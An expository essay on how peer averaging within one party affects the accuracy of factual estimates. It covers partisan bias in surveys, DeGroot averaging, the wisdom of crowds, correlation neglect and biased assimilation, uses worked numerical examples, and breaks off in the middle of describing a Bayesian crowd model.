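# Peer Averaging in Like-Minded Groups: Echo Chambers, Social Influence and Partisan Error

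## Partisan errors about facts and the question of like-minded groups

Supporters of rival political parties often disagree about facts, such as how many people are out of work, and each side's answers tend to favor its own politicians. Peer averaging is a simple form of social influence in which a person answers a question with a number, sees the average of other people's numbers, and then decides whether to change the answer. When everyone in the group belongs to the same party, the group may settle more firmly on its shared mistake, or it may become more accurate, since even a biased group contains some people who know more than others.

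In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) asked American Democrats and Republicans how the unemployment rate had changed between January 2009, when Barack Obama, a Democrat, took office, and February 2012. It had risen by 0.5 percentage points. The Democrats' average answer works out to a rise of about 0.7 points and the Republicans' to about 1.7. Both groups overestimated the rise, but the Republicans did so by more.

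Those people answered alone. Suppose every Republican then saw the figure 1.7 and could answer again. Someone who had guessed 3 would have reason to lower their answer towards the truth, but someone who had guessed the correct figure, 0.5, would have reason to raise theirs. Where the group ends up depends on which of them changes their answer more.

### Measuring the gap

In this field, an estimate is a numerical answer to a factual question with a known true value. The group mean is the average of a group's estimates in a given round, and the partisan gap is the difference between the two parties' group means on the same question. In the unemployment case, the gap is about one percentage point.

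Researchers who pool many questions need a common scale, and their choice affects the size of the gaps and errors they report. Bullock and his co-authors recoded every answer to run from 0 (the most Republican answer available) to 1 (the most Democratic), then subtracted the Republican mean from the Democratic one. On unemployment under Obama, the Republican mean was 0.378 and the Democratic mean 0.552, a gap of 0.174. That gap depends on the range of available answers, which ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 4. The same guesses on a range twice as wide would give half the gap. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, express each group's error as a percentage of the true value. This avoids arbitrary endpoints but inflates errors when the true value is close to zero. For example, a mean of 1.7 counts as an error of 240 percent if the true value is 0.5.

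A third method compares the share of people on each side who answer correctly, ignoring the size of their errors. Roush and Sood (2022), in *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, did this for 187 questions from 47 American surveys and found an average gap of only six and a half percentage points. In roughly 30 percent of cases, partisans were less likely than their opponents to know the fact that suited their own party. Striking examples, such as the belief that Obama was born abroad, are therefore a poor guide to partisan gaps on ordinary factual questions.

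### Belief or cheering

Partisans can give different answers to a factual question without holding different beliefs. A Republican may know that unemployment barely rose under Obama but say otherwise because they enjoy it, just as a football fan might insist that a mediocre striker is world class.

Bullock and his co-authors tested whether rewarding correct answers would narrow the partisan gap. In a 2008 online survey, 419 Democrats and Republicans had 20 seconds to answer each factual question. Some learned that every correct answer would enter them in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, an incentive worth about 17 cents per answer. The average partisan gap was 0.118 without the incentive and 0.053 with it, a reduction of 55 percent. A second experiment, in 2012, paid people between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer, and the gap fell by 60 percent, from 0.145 to 0.058.

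The paper explains these results with a small model. A respondent chooses between an answer that favours her party and one that does not. Let *p* be the probability she attaches to the party answer being correct, *c* the value she puts on cheering for her side, and *I* the payment for a correct answer. The party answer is worth (1 + *I*)*p* + *c* to her, and the other answer (1 + *I*)(1 − *p*). She therefore gives the party answer whenever *c* is at least (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*). If she thinks the party answer has a 30 percent chance of being right, then without payment a *c* of 0.4 is enough for her to give it. A payment of *I* = 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, and some people will switch. But if she has no idea which answer is right, so that *p* is 0.5, the threshold is zero whatever the payment, and paying for correct answers cannot stop her from cheering.

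The second experiment also offered some people a smaller sum for admitting that they did not know. About 48 percent of their answers were "don't know", even though a correct answer paid three to five times as much, and the partisan gap shrank to 0.028, about 80 percent below its original size. On a question about unemployment under George W. Bush, those averages correspond to a gap of about 0.9 percentage points with no incentive, 0.4 with payment for correct answers, and 0.2 with payment for both correct and "don't know" answers.

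It is harder to say why paying people for correct answers shrinks the partisan gap. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz 2019) reviewed nine experiments that encouraged people to be accurate and found that six of them cut partisan differences by at least half. Payment may stop people from cheering for their party with answers they don't believe. But it may also make them think harder instead of relying on whatever memory or rule of thumb suits their party, a habit the paper calls congenial inference. A payment experiment cannot distinguish between these two effects. The cleanest evidence of cheering the paper describes comes from a study by Brian Schaffner and Luks, Samantha, in which people could answer without searching their memory. They saw photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and were asked which had more people in it. Fifteen percent of Trump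 voters picked the wrong one, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters.

Photographs are an unusual case, though, and for most questions ignorance looks like the larger factor. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) found that in a typical commercial poll design, partisans were 35 percentage points more likely to pick the correct answer when it suited their party. When they offered a "don't know" option and discouraged guessing, the gap fell to about 21 points. They attribute the difference to partisan guessing by people who don't know the answer, not to lying by people who do. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reported on research in the *American Journal of Political Science* that disputes this whole line of argument and concluded that the disagreements mostly reflect genuine differences in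 belief.

The payment experiments show that many partisan answers are loosely held, though they don't prove that partisans secretly agree. This matters for peer averaging because people who were guessing have little reason to defend their guesses once they see what others said. People who were cheering for their party may stop when they are paid for accuracy. Both would change their answers, but only those who were guessing would have learned anything from the group.

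### Galton's ox and the trouble with a shared lean

The hope that a group might correct itself goes back to a livestock competition. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) examined 787 estimates of an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing. The median estimate was 1,207 pounds, 0.8 percent above the true weight of 1,198. *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean estimate matched the weight exactly.

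The combined estimate of many people can be accurate even when most of their individual estimates are not, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. It works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If two people guess 1,100 and 1,300 pounds for an ox that weighs 1,200, each is wrong by 100, but their average is exactly right. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, distinguishes the error of the average from the average error.

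Averaging cancels out individual errors only under certain conditions. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, conventional accounts assume that people's errors are uncorrelated and that people are right on average. A group drawn from one party is likely to break the second assumption on questions where party matters. If Republicans' estimates average a mistaken 1.7, polling ten thousand more Republicans will measure that average more precisely without correcting the error. Keeping them apart does not help either. *Making better decisions in groups* notes that members of the same party are likely to interpret new information alike whether or not they discuss it.

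Letting people see each other's answers could make this worse, because their errors would then become correlated as well. This was long the standard worry about social influence, but Becker argues that it does not always hold. He distinguishes collected intelligence, which a statistician gets by combining independent answers, from collective intelligence, which arises when people influence one another. He holds that collective intelligence can exceed collected intelligence under the right conditions.

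### Bubbles and echo chambers

Like-minded groups form easily because of homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. In *Partisanship Meets Social Networks*, Baldassarri and de Jong cite tentative recent evidence that Americans' close ties are becoming more politically uniform. In a homogeneous network, everyone connects only to people on the same political side, while a bipartisan network includes members of both sides.

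Most people would call the first kind an echo chamber, which loosely means a setting in which people hear mostly their own side. Researchers have defined the term more precisely in several ways. Cooper, Fahey and Jones (2025), in *Biased perceptions of public opinion don’t define echo chambers*, list studies that measure it through opinions, interactions, reinforcement and group identity.

C. Thi Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, thinks the loose sense of "echo chamber" conflates two different problems. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone might choose Facebook friends because they are funny or kind, then start getting news from them and never hear the other side. Members of an echo chamber, in his stricter sense, share core beliefs that include reasons to distrust anyone who does not hold them. His main example, taken from Kathleen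 Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, is the radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose steady attacks on the mainstream media gave listeners reasons to dismiss contrary reports before hearing them.

Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. People in a bubble have no prior reason to reject outside voices, so exposure to the evidence they are missing can burst the bubble. In an echo chamber, the same exposure may strengthen the group's beliefs, because members already expect outsiders to be hostile.

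Nguyen also warns against gaining confidence from agreement inside a bubble. Someone who chooses advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet learns nothing new when they all support it. The average answer within one's own party is partly this kind of confirmation, since members of the same party were already likely to lean the same way. People who see that average should discount it somewhat, but whether they do is an empirical question.

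### The experiment and its three possible results

The usual experiment follows a procedure that Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) used. Each person answers a question alone, then sees the average answer of their neighbours in the network and can revise their own. This step is repeated once, so everybody gives three answers to each question. Becker's experiments also include a control group whose members revise without seeing anyone else's answers, which separates the effect of the group from that of thinking again. To study partisan groups, researchers choose questions on which the parties differ and connect people only to their own side.

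This setting is an echo chamber in the ordinary sense, but Nguyen would call it a bubble, because the other party is absent and nothing in the procedure teaches participants to distrust it. Participants may already distrust the other party, but they have little chance to act on that distrust in a homogeneous network of this kind.

A group that starts out wrong can then change in three ways. In correction, the group mean moves towards the truth. In entrenchment, the mean stays wrong while the spread of estimates within the group (the dispersion) shrinks. In amplification, the mean moves further from the truth. For example, five Republicans might answer the Obama unemployment question, where the truth is 0.5, and all see their average of 1.7, while the Democrats' mean stays at 0.7.

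| | Start | Correction | Entrenchment | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves | – | The two highest move to 1.7 | Everyone moves halfway to 1.7 | The three lowest move to 1.7 |
| Estimates | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.0 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.7, 1.7 | 1.1, 1.35, 1.6, 2.1, 2.35 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, 2.5, 3.0 |
| Group mean | 1.7 | 1.28 | 1.7 | 2.12 |
| Dispersion (highest minus lowest) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
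| Average individual error | 1.2 | 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.62 |
| Partisan gap | 1.0 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 1.42 |

The dispersion falls by about half in every case, so growing agreement within a group does not indicate whether it is becoming more accurate.

The other quantities can also change independently. If the five guesses had fallen on both sides of the truth, individual errors could have shrunk without changing the group mean, because people on both sides would have moved inwards. The partisan gap is the most misleading quantity. If the Democrats' mean rose from 0.7 to 1.2 while the Republicans' stayed at 1.7, the gap would halve and the parties would look less polarised, even though the Democrats had become less accurate and the Republicans had not improved.

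In the best-known experiment on partisan questions, as Chuang and colleagues recount it, both parties' average estimates moved closer to the truth after people saw only their own side's average, and the gap between the parties narrowed. Other studies of social influence have found gains in accuracy for groups and individuals, but also systematic bias, herding and groupthink.

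## What repeated averaging does to a group's beliefs

Most research on peer averaging builds on a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each member of a group starts with an estimate. In every round, members see what their peers currently think and move some of the way towards it:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × average of peers' estimates

The number *a* is the person's social weight, the share of the revised estimate that comes from peers. Someone with *a* = 0 keeps their own answer, and someone with *a* = 1 replaces it with the peers' average. Each person's *a* stays the same from round to round. In the general version, people can also trust some peers more than others, so the peers' average is weighted.

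Averaging peers' estimates is a sensible way to learn for a single round. Golub and Jackson (2010) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that if people's estimates are independent and their errors follow a bell curve, an ideal statistician would also take a weighted average, with more weight on more reliable people. By the second round, however, a peer's estimate already contains some of other people's first answers, perhaps including one's own, and people in the model go on averaging as if it were new information. Economists call this failure to account for repetition "persuasion bias."

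### Four people and a wrong average

Suppose four people estimate 5, 6, 8 and 9 on a question whose true answer is 5. The group mean is 7. Everyone sees that mean and has a social weight of 0.5, so each person moves halfway to 7. The new estimates are 6, 6.5, 7.5 and 8, and the group mean is still 7. The person who had the right answer is now wrong by 1, the person who guessed 9 is now at 8, and the average distance from the truth is still 2.

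Another round gives 6.5, 6.75, 7.25 and 7.5. After four rounds, all the estimates lie between 6.875 and 7.125. Each round halves the range of estimates, so it approaches zero, while the mean stays the same. The group's beliefs can become entrenched in this way without anyone being stubborn or dishonest.

The same thing happens when people see only some of the others, as long as everyone has the same number of mutual ties, *k*, and the same *a*. Each person's old estimate has weight 1 − *a* in their own new estimate and weight *a*/*k* in the new estimate of each of their *k* neighbours. These weights add up to 1, so each old estimate counts exactly once in the new total, as it did in the old one.

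According to Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, full agreement also requires that everyone pay attention to everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, and that the network not lock people into a regular cycle. For example, two people who each adopt the other's answer outright will keep swapping answers forever, but they will converge if even one of them gives some weight to their own previous estimate.

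### The group's error and its members' errors

Average absolute error stayed at 2 in the example, but average squared error fell from 6.5 to 4.625 after one round. The reason is an identity that Scott Page called the diversity prediction theorem, which Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, state as follows:

squared error of the group mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

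Variance is the average squared distance from the group mean. In the example, the identity gives 4 = 6.5 − 2.5 before the revision and 4 = 4.625 − 0.625 after it. It holds for any set of numbers. Each person's signed distance from the truth is their distance from the group mean plus the group mean's distance from the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging over the group leaves only the variance and the squared distance of the group mean from the truth, because the signed distances from the group mean add up to zero.

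Variance and individual error can rise or fall together, so the theorem does not guarantee that diversity makes groups accurate. Here averaging reduced both by 1.875 and left the group's error unchanged.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, use the identity that the change in members' average squared error equals the change in the squared error of the group mean plus the change in the variance of members' beliefs. When beliefs converge, members can therefore become more accurate on average even if the group mean gets somewhat worse. The identity is true by algebra, but whether beliefs converge is an empirical question. In 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, variance fell in 90 percent and rose in 9 percent. They conclude that individuals improve under nearly all conditions, including many that make the group less accurate.

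I would put less weight on that conclusion for like-minded groups, because it depends on squaring the errors.

Suppose the social weights in the group of four are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so that the person with the right answer moves the most. The estimates become 6.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5, and the mean rises to 7.25. Average squared error falls from 6.5 to 5.75, but average absolute error rises from 2 to 2.25. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the improvement in the estimate that started at 9 outweighs the new error in the one that started at 5. When everyone errs on the same side of the truth, the average absolute error equals the distance from the group mean to the truth, so it falls only if the mean moves closer to the truth. Partisan groups answering partisan questions can come close to that situation.

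### Who moves and who stays put

The mean does move when people differ in how far they give way. Let *m* be the group mean, which everyone sees, and let *x* be a person's estimate and *a* their social weight. That person moves by −*a*(*x* − *m*). Averaging these moves over the group gives a short formula:

change in group mean = −Cov(*a*, *x*)

Cov(*a*, *x*) is positive when people with higher estimates also tend to have higher social weights. The formula does not include the truth, so a group becomes more accurate only if the people who give way most happen to be on the opposite side of the mean from the truth.

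If the accurate people in the group of four are the stubborn ones, with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 from the lowest estimate to the highest, the covariance is 0.625 and the mean falls to 6.375. Reversing the weights makes the extreme people stubborn, and the mean rises to 7.625.

| | Start | Equal weights | Accurate people stubborn | Extreme people stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social weights | – | 0.5 for everyone | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
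| Estimates | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 6, 6.5, 7.5, 8 | 5, 6.25, 7.25, 7 | 7, 6.75, 7.75, 9 |
| Group mean (truth is 5) | 7 | 7 | 6.375 | 7.625 |
| Squared error of the mean | 4 | 4 | 1.89 | 6.89 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average squared error | 6.5 | 4.625 | 2.66 | 7.66 |
| Average absolute error | 2 | 2 | 1.375 | 2.625 |
| Result | – | Entrenchment | Correction | Amplification |

Stubborn people have more influence on the group. When the accurate people are stubborn, the person who guessed 5 supplies 37.5 percent of the new group mean and the person who guessed 9 only 12.5 percent, although both see the same thing and are equally visible. Further rounds increase the effect. If everyone keeps seeing the group mean, each person's share of the final consensus is proportional to 1/*a*. For example, if the two lower guessers give the group mean a weight of 0.25 and the two higher ones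 give it 0.75, the mean falls from 7 to 6.625 in one round and eventually to 6.25. If just one person gives the group mean a weight of exactly zero, everyone else eventually moves to that person's answer, which in the table would be 5 in one case and 9 in the other.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola devised a way to measure this tendency in real groups. Their revision coefficient is the correlation between the size of people's first errors and how much they revise between their first and last answers, adjusted for the gap between their first answer and their neighbours' average. To calculate it, they take the error and the revision, remove the part of each that the gap predicts, and correlate what remains.

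The adjustment matters because people far from the average have further to move. Suppose four people guess 5, 5, 6 and 12 when the truth is 5, and all move halfway to the mean of 7. The person at 12 is the most wrong and moves the most, but everyone has the same social weight, so the mean stays at 7. Without the adjustment, this group would seem to revise in a helpful way. In the table, the coefficient is about 0.98 when the accurate people are stubborn and −0.98 when the extreme people are stubborn.

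Becker and his co-authors suggest two reasons why accurate people might move less. They may have some sense of how reliable their answers are, or people who concentrate on the question may both answer better and pay less attention to others. Researchers have found positive coefficients in estimation tasks, and *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports them among clinicians. Even a weak tendency can move a group towards the truth. In the line that Becker's team fitted to their data, the weight people put on their own answer fell by only 0.05 for each standard deviation of error. By the covariance formula, a group whose members all err on the same side would then move about a twentieth of a standard deviation towards the truth in the first round.

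A positive coefficient does not guarantee correction. Pilgrim and Becker split the movement of the mean into calibration, the extent to which accurate people have more influence, and herding, the extent to which people near the average have more influence. The group mean at first moves towards the truth only when calibration outweighs herding, and very strong calibration can make the mean less accurate. If the truth in the group of four were 7.1, the mean of 7 would be off by 0.1, while the most accurate individual, at 8, would be off by 0.9. The group would therefore do worse by adopting that person's estimate. Stubborn accurate people help most when the group mean starts well away from the truth, as it does when members of a party lean the same way.

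### People with many listeners

The pattern of ties can have the same effect as stubbornness. Suppose the person who guessed 9 sees the average of the other three, who see only that person's guess, and everyone has a social weight of 0.5. After one round, the group mean rises from 7 to 7.67. If the person who guessed 5 were at the centre instead, it would fall to 6.33. When ties are mutual and people weight their neighbours equally, a person's share of the final consensus is proportional to their number of ties. The centre of a star network like this one therefore has half the influence, whatever the group's size.

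In simulations by Becker and his co-authors, as the network became more centralised, the outcome depended more on the central person's belief and less on the link between accuracy and stubbornness. The central person can help the group without being accurate. If the truth is 5, the group mean is 7 and the central person says 2, that person is further from the truth than the mean but still pulls it in the right direction.

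Golub and Jackson call a growing network wise if the consensus it reaches by averaging gets ever closer to the truth as members join. Their condition is that the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero as the group grows. If ties are mutual and people pay equal attention to all their neighbours, the largest number of ties anyone has must become negligible relative to the total. A star network fails this condition however large it grows. So does any network in which a small, fixed set of people gets a lasting share of everyone's attention, even indirectly. Whether the consensus is accurate does not depend on how quickly the group reaches it.

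Golub and Jackson's proof assumes that people's first estimates scatter independently around the true value. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, drops the assumption that people are unbiased, which he calls largely implausible. In his model, people come to trust those who were close to the truth on earlier topics. Even so, when some people start out biased, the consensus is generally a blend of biased and unbiased views, and with enough biased people it can end up arbitrarily far from the truth. Golub and Jackson's condition on influence protects a group from the errors of a few prominent people, but not from an error that most members share. A network of Republicans with equal influence would satisfy the condition and still settle on their shared overestimate of the rise in unemployment.

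The estimates of people who follow the same news are also probably not independent. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives the variance of the consensus in terms of each person's influence and the covariances between their opinions. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.3 and everyone has equal influence, that variance cannot fall below 30 percent of a single person's however large the group is, and a group of a million would do little better than a group of fifty.

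### Where the group starts

When a quantity has no upper limit, many people guess low and a few guess extremely high, so the mean can be far from the typical answer. Three people who say 1, 10 and 100 have a mean of 37 and a middle answer of 10. If all three see the mean and move towards it by the same fraction, the mean stays at 37 but the middle answer rises. This brings the middle answer closer to the truth if the truth is 50, but further from it if the truth is 10. If the truth is 15, moving a fifth of the way to the mean brings the middle answer to 15.4, but a much larger move takes it well past the truth.

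Mavrodiev and colleagues built a simulation around this effect to explain an experiment in which social influence made people's answers more alike without making them better. Each simulated person is pulled towards both the group's mean and their own original answer, with a little random noise. The researchers judged each group by its geometric mean, which equals the median for skewed estimates like these and always rises under influence. Groups that began far below the truth improved at virtually every strength of influence, while groups that began above it got worse. Groups that began just below it improved under mild influence but got worse under strong influence.

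Averaging can raise the median answer only as far as the mean, and the wider the initial spread, the further the mean lies above the median. Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude that whether social influence helps or harms crowds is an "ill-defined" question until one knows where the group started. They limit this result to cases where people's accuracy doesn't affect how they revise, so a positive revision coefficient could change the outcome.

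On a partisan question with no upper limit, the same upward drift would make the party that guesses too low more accurate and the party that guesses too high less accurate. Questions with a narrow range of plausible answers, such as the change in the unemployment rate, allow much less drift.

Influential individuals can also make a group more accurate when its initial guesses are skewed. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues point out in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that a few wild guesses can dominate a plain average. Giving extra weight to one person chosen at random often reduces the error, because that person is unlikely to be a wild guesser. They re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups had smaller errors with centralised influence where a skewed distribution described the initial guesses better than a bell curve did,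 and with decentralised influence where the bell curve fit better.

### How well averaging describes people

In the experiment by Becker and his co-authors, 83.5 percent of first revisions ended between the person's old answer and their neighbours' average, counting people who did not move. Nine percent moved away from their neighbours' average and the rest overshot it. Among those who behaved as DeGroot's model predicts, the mean social weight fell from 0.37 in the first revision to 0.26 in the second, whereas the model keeps it constant. The team's simulations suggest that this decline slightly reduces the effects without changing their direction.

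Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, question whether people average others' opinions. If nine people say 100 and one says 0, the average is 90, but someone who wants to follow the crowd will probably say 100. They compared averaging with a model in which people favour answers that lie close to other answers, using data from participants who estimated the correlation in a scatter plot after seeing up to three other people's guesses. By their main measure of fit, the conformity model did better in all five conditions where participants could see others' guesses. In their simulations, conformity often moved a population's average away from the middle of the scale faster than averaging did.

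Those participants saw individual guesses. People who see only their party's average cannot tell where the answers cluster, so averaging is a more natural description of what they do. On a social network, where people read one another's posts, more people could adopt a popular wrong answer than the group mean would suggest.

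## Models in which like-minded people exchange evidence

A weighted average cannot be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest, so repeated averaging cannot move anyone outside the group's initial range of estimates. If the highest estimate among some Republicans is 3, nobody can be above 3 after one round. The same is true of later rounds, because each starts from numbers no higher than 3. If the most extreme member is stubborn or widely heard, they can pull the group mean towards their own estimate, but averaging alone cannot move it past that estimate.

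Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved that a round of DeGroot averaging never increases total disagreement across a network, however strongly people prefer others like themselves. They measured disagreement by squaring the difference in opinion between each pair of connected people, weighting it by the strength of the tie, and adding up the results. They concluded that homophily alone does not polarise a society.

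The result covers only disagreement between people who are connected. Suppose four Republicans estimate 5, 6, 8 and 9, four Democrats estimate 1, 2, 4 and 5, and there are no ties between the parties. If the Republican at 9 and the Democrat at 1 are each the centre of their party's star network, one round of averaging with a social weight of 0.5 moves the Republican mean from 7 to 7.67 and the Democratic mean from 3 to 2.33. The partisan gap grows from 4 to 5.33, although nobody has moved outside their party's original range. Dandekar and his co-authors acknowledge that averaging can increase disagreement measured across all pairs of people.

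A group can move past its most extreme member if people treat what they hear as evidence. Suppose three people expected no change in unemployment. Each then saw a different report of a 2-point rise, gave it the same weight as their expectation, and estimated a 1-point rise. If they average their estimates, they stay at 1. But if they learn that there were three independent reports, they should all estimate 1.5, because the reports together have three times the weight of their shared expectation. So it can be right for people to become more extreme than any of them was before they talked, but it is a mistake if the evidence is weaker than it looks.

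Most models of this kind replace the numerical estimate with a degree of belief, a probability between 0 and 1 that some claim is true. An example is the false claim that unemployment rose by more than a percentage point between Obama taking office and February 2012.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) showed that when people fail to allow for repeated information (persuasion bias), a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. People in the model still average, so the group's answers stay within their original range, but some people's first answers count for more than others'.

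Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested this with groups of four. Each person received a private, slightly inaccurate signal about an unknown number, then exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds. In one network, person 1 was heard by all three others, persons 3 and 4 by two each, and person 2 by one. The signals were equally reliable, so each should have received a weight of 25 percent. The model predicts weights of 38, 7, 19 and 36 percent for persons 1 to 4. In the model, person 4 has nearly twice the influence of person 3, despite having the same number of listeners, because person 1 listens to person 4.

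If persons 1 to 4 started with 9, 5, 6 and 8, these weights would give a consensus of about 7.8 instead of 7. With experience, the weights in the experiment came close to the predicted ones. In a balanced network, where everyone spoke and listened to two others, the estimates moved towards equal weighting, as the model predicts.

Repetition has a stronger effect when people add up evidence instead of averaging estimates. Levy and Razin, in *Echo Chambers and Their Effects on Economic and Political Outcomes*, call the error correlation neglect: people treat sources as independent when the sources share an origin. If *q* stands for each person's belief and everyone began at 0.5, the combined belief is

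(product of all the *q*s) / (product of all the *q*s + product of all the (1 − *q*)s)

Suppose ten Republicans read the same article and each becomes 60 percent sure of the false claim about unemployment. A belief of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1, and the formula multiplies the odds. If the ten count one another's beliefs as separate evidence, they reach odds of about 58 to 1, or 98 percent. They should have stayed at 60 percent, since they have only one article between them. If they had read ten independent articles of the same quality, 98 percent would have been correct.

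If everyone starts above one half, the combined belief is higher than any individual's. For example, beliefs of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 combine to 0.87. If everyone starts below one half, the combined belief is lower than any individual's, so two separate camps move apart. One completely certain person makes everyone else certain too.

People may suspect some overlap between their sources and discount for it. Levy and Razin show that this does not help much when there are many sources, because enough agreeing sources will still produce near-certainty if the discount has a fixed limit. Overlap is also common, and they cite research that found only 32 percent of online news content to be original. *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic* (2018) applies the same rule to repeated communication in networks and finds that beliefs can polarise, unlike under DeGroot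 averaging.

### Giving more weight to agreeable evidence

Biased assimilation means accepting evidence that supports one's view at face value while examining contrary evidence critically. In the classic experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two articles, one finding that it deterred crime and the other finding that it did not. Both sides thought the article they agreed with was more convincing, and both became more extreme after reading the two articles.

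Dandekar and his co-authors added this habit to DeGroot's model. Let *x* be a person's belief, *s* the average belief of their neighbours, *w* the weight they put on their own belief relative to their neighbours', and *b* the strength of their bias. Then

new belief = (*wx* + *x*^*b* × *s*) / (*w* + *x*^*b* × *s* + (1 − *x*)^*b* × (1 − *s*))

When *b* is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary averaging. Suppose *w* is 1 and a person at 0.7 hears evenly mixed opinion (*s* = 0.5). An unbiased person moves to 0.6, but one with *b* = 2 moves to 0.73. Someone who starts at 0.3 with the same bias moves to 0.27. The same mixed opinion moves the two biased people further apart, as in the death-penalty result.

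To see how bias interacts with homophily, they studied two groups of equal size. Everyone in one group starts at the same belief above one half, everyone in the other starts equally far below it, and nobody gives their own earlier belief any separate weight. Let *h* be how many times likelier a tie is within a group than across groups. There are three possible outcomes:

- If *b* is at least 1, the groups move to complete certainty on opposite sides.
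- If *b* is below 1 but at least 2/(*h* + 1), they settle at two different beliefs and stay there.
- If *b* is below 2/(*h* + 1), everyone ends at 0.5.

For example, when *h* is 9 the lower threshold is 0.2. With *b* = 0.5, groups that start at 0.6 and 0.4 end at about 0.98 and 0.02. With *b* = 0.1 they converge on 0.5.

As *h* grows, the lower threshold shrinks towards zero. In a completely homogeneous network that starts in agreement, the formula implies that any bias is enough to move members towards certainty. If all members start at 0.7 and *b* is only 0.5, one round with *w* = 1 moves them to 0.73, and later rounds move them further. Homophily does not polarise people who average, but it makes even a mild bias much more damaging.

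The model does not specify which position is true, so it describes divergence but not error. Dandekar and his co-authors did not estimate how large *b* is in real people, leaving that to experiments.

### Trusting people who agree

People often don't know a source's track record, so they may judge it by how plausible its claims sound. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, a listener might come to think a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the stranger much less reliable. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated how this habit affects a group.

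Suppose a listener is 80 percent sure of a claim and thinks a source is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If the source denies the claim, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, lowers the listener's belief to 63 percent and their confidence that the source is an expert from 50 to 34 percent. If the source affirms the claim, the figures rise to 90 and 60 percent. A second listener who was 80 percent sure that the claim was false would change their view of the source in the opposite direction. The two listeners would then disagree about how seriously to take anything the source said next.

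The simulated agents in Hahn's study all began with a belief of 0.5 in a single claim. Over 50 steps, they sometimes received evidence from the world that was right 55, 66 or 75 percent of the time, and sometimes heard other agents assert a view. Some agents adjusted their trust in each source in the way just described. Others always assumed that sources were right 66 percent of the time. Each agent also had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated, so any difference between the two came from communication.

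The two kinds of agent were about equally accurate. Communication improved accuracy when evidence from the world was good and reduced it when the evidence was poor. The researchers called a population polarised if it contained at least one agent more than 99.9 percent sure of the claim and another less than 0.1 percent sure. Shadow agents with fixed trust never polarised. Adjusting trust produced polarisation even without communication, and communication produced it even with fixed trust. Together, they could produce more polarisation than the sum of their separate effects. Polarisation became more common as networks grew from 30 to 90 agents.

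The agents also showed correlation neglect, because they treated their sources as independent. This may be why agents with fixed trust polarised, since neighbours could take one another's repetition of an early mistake as confirmation.

Agents who adjust their trust can reproduce the death-penalty result without wanting to protect their opinions, because the two sides come to view the source differently. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, also found that beliefs can diverge on the same evidence when people start with different views of a source's reliability, even if their views on the claim do not affect how they process the evidence.

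This habit could cause trouble in a like-minded group even when there are no outsiders to distrust. If most members believe something false, a member who denies it will seem unreliable and would lose influence for being right. A group can correct itself when the opposite happens and the members who are right have more influence.

### Meeting people who already agree

Polarisation can also come from whom people choose to talk to. *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* simulates 20 agents who each hold six arguments for or against a position and exchange them in pairs. According to the theory behind the model, exchanging arguments can split a group into opposed camps only if people prefer partners who resemble them.

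In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) asked whether this happens when everybody reasons well and shares honestly. Their model has 100 agents and two possible states of the world, A and B, of which A is true. Each agent starts undecided and receives one piece of evidence, a signal for A or B together with the probability that the signal is right. That probability averages 0.59, so about 41 agents lean towards B after receiving their evidence.

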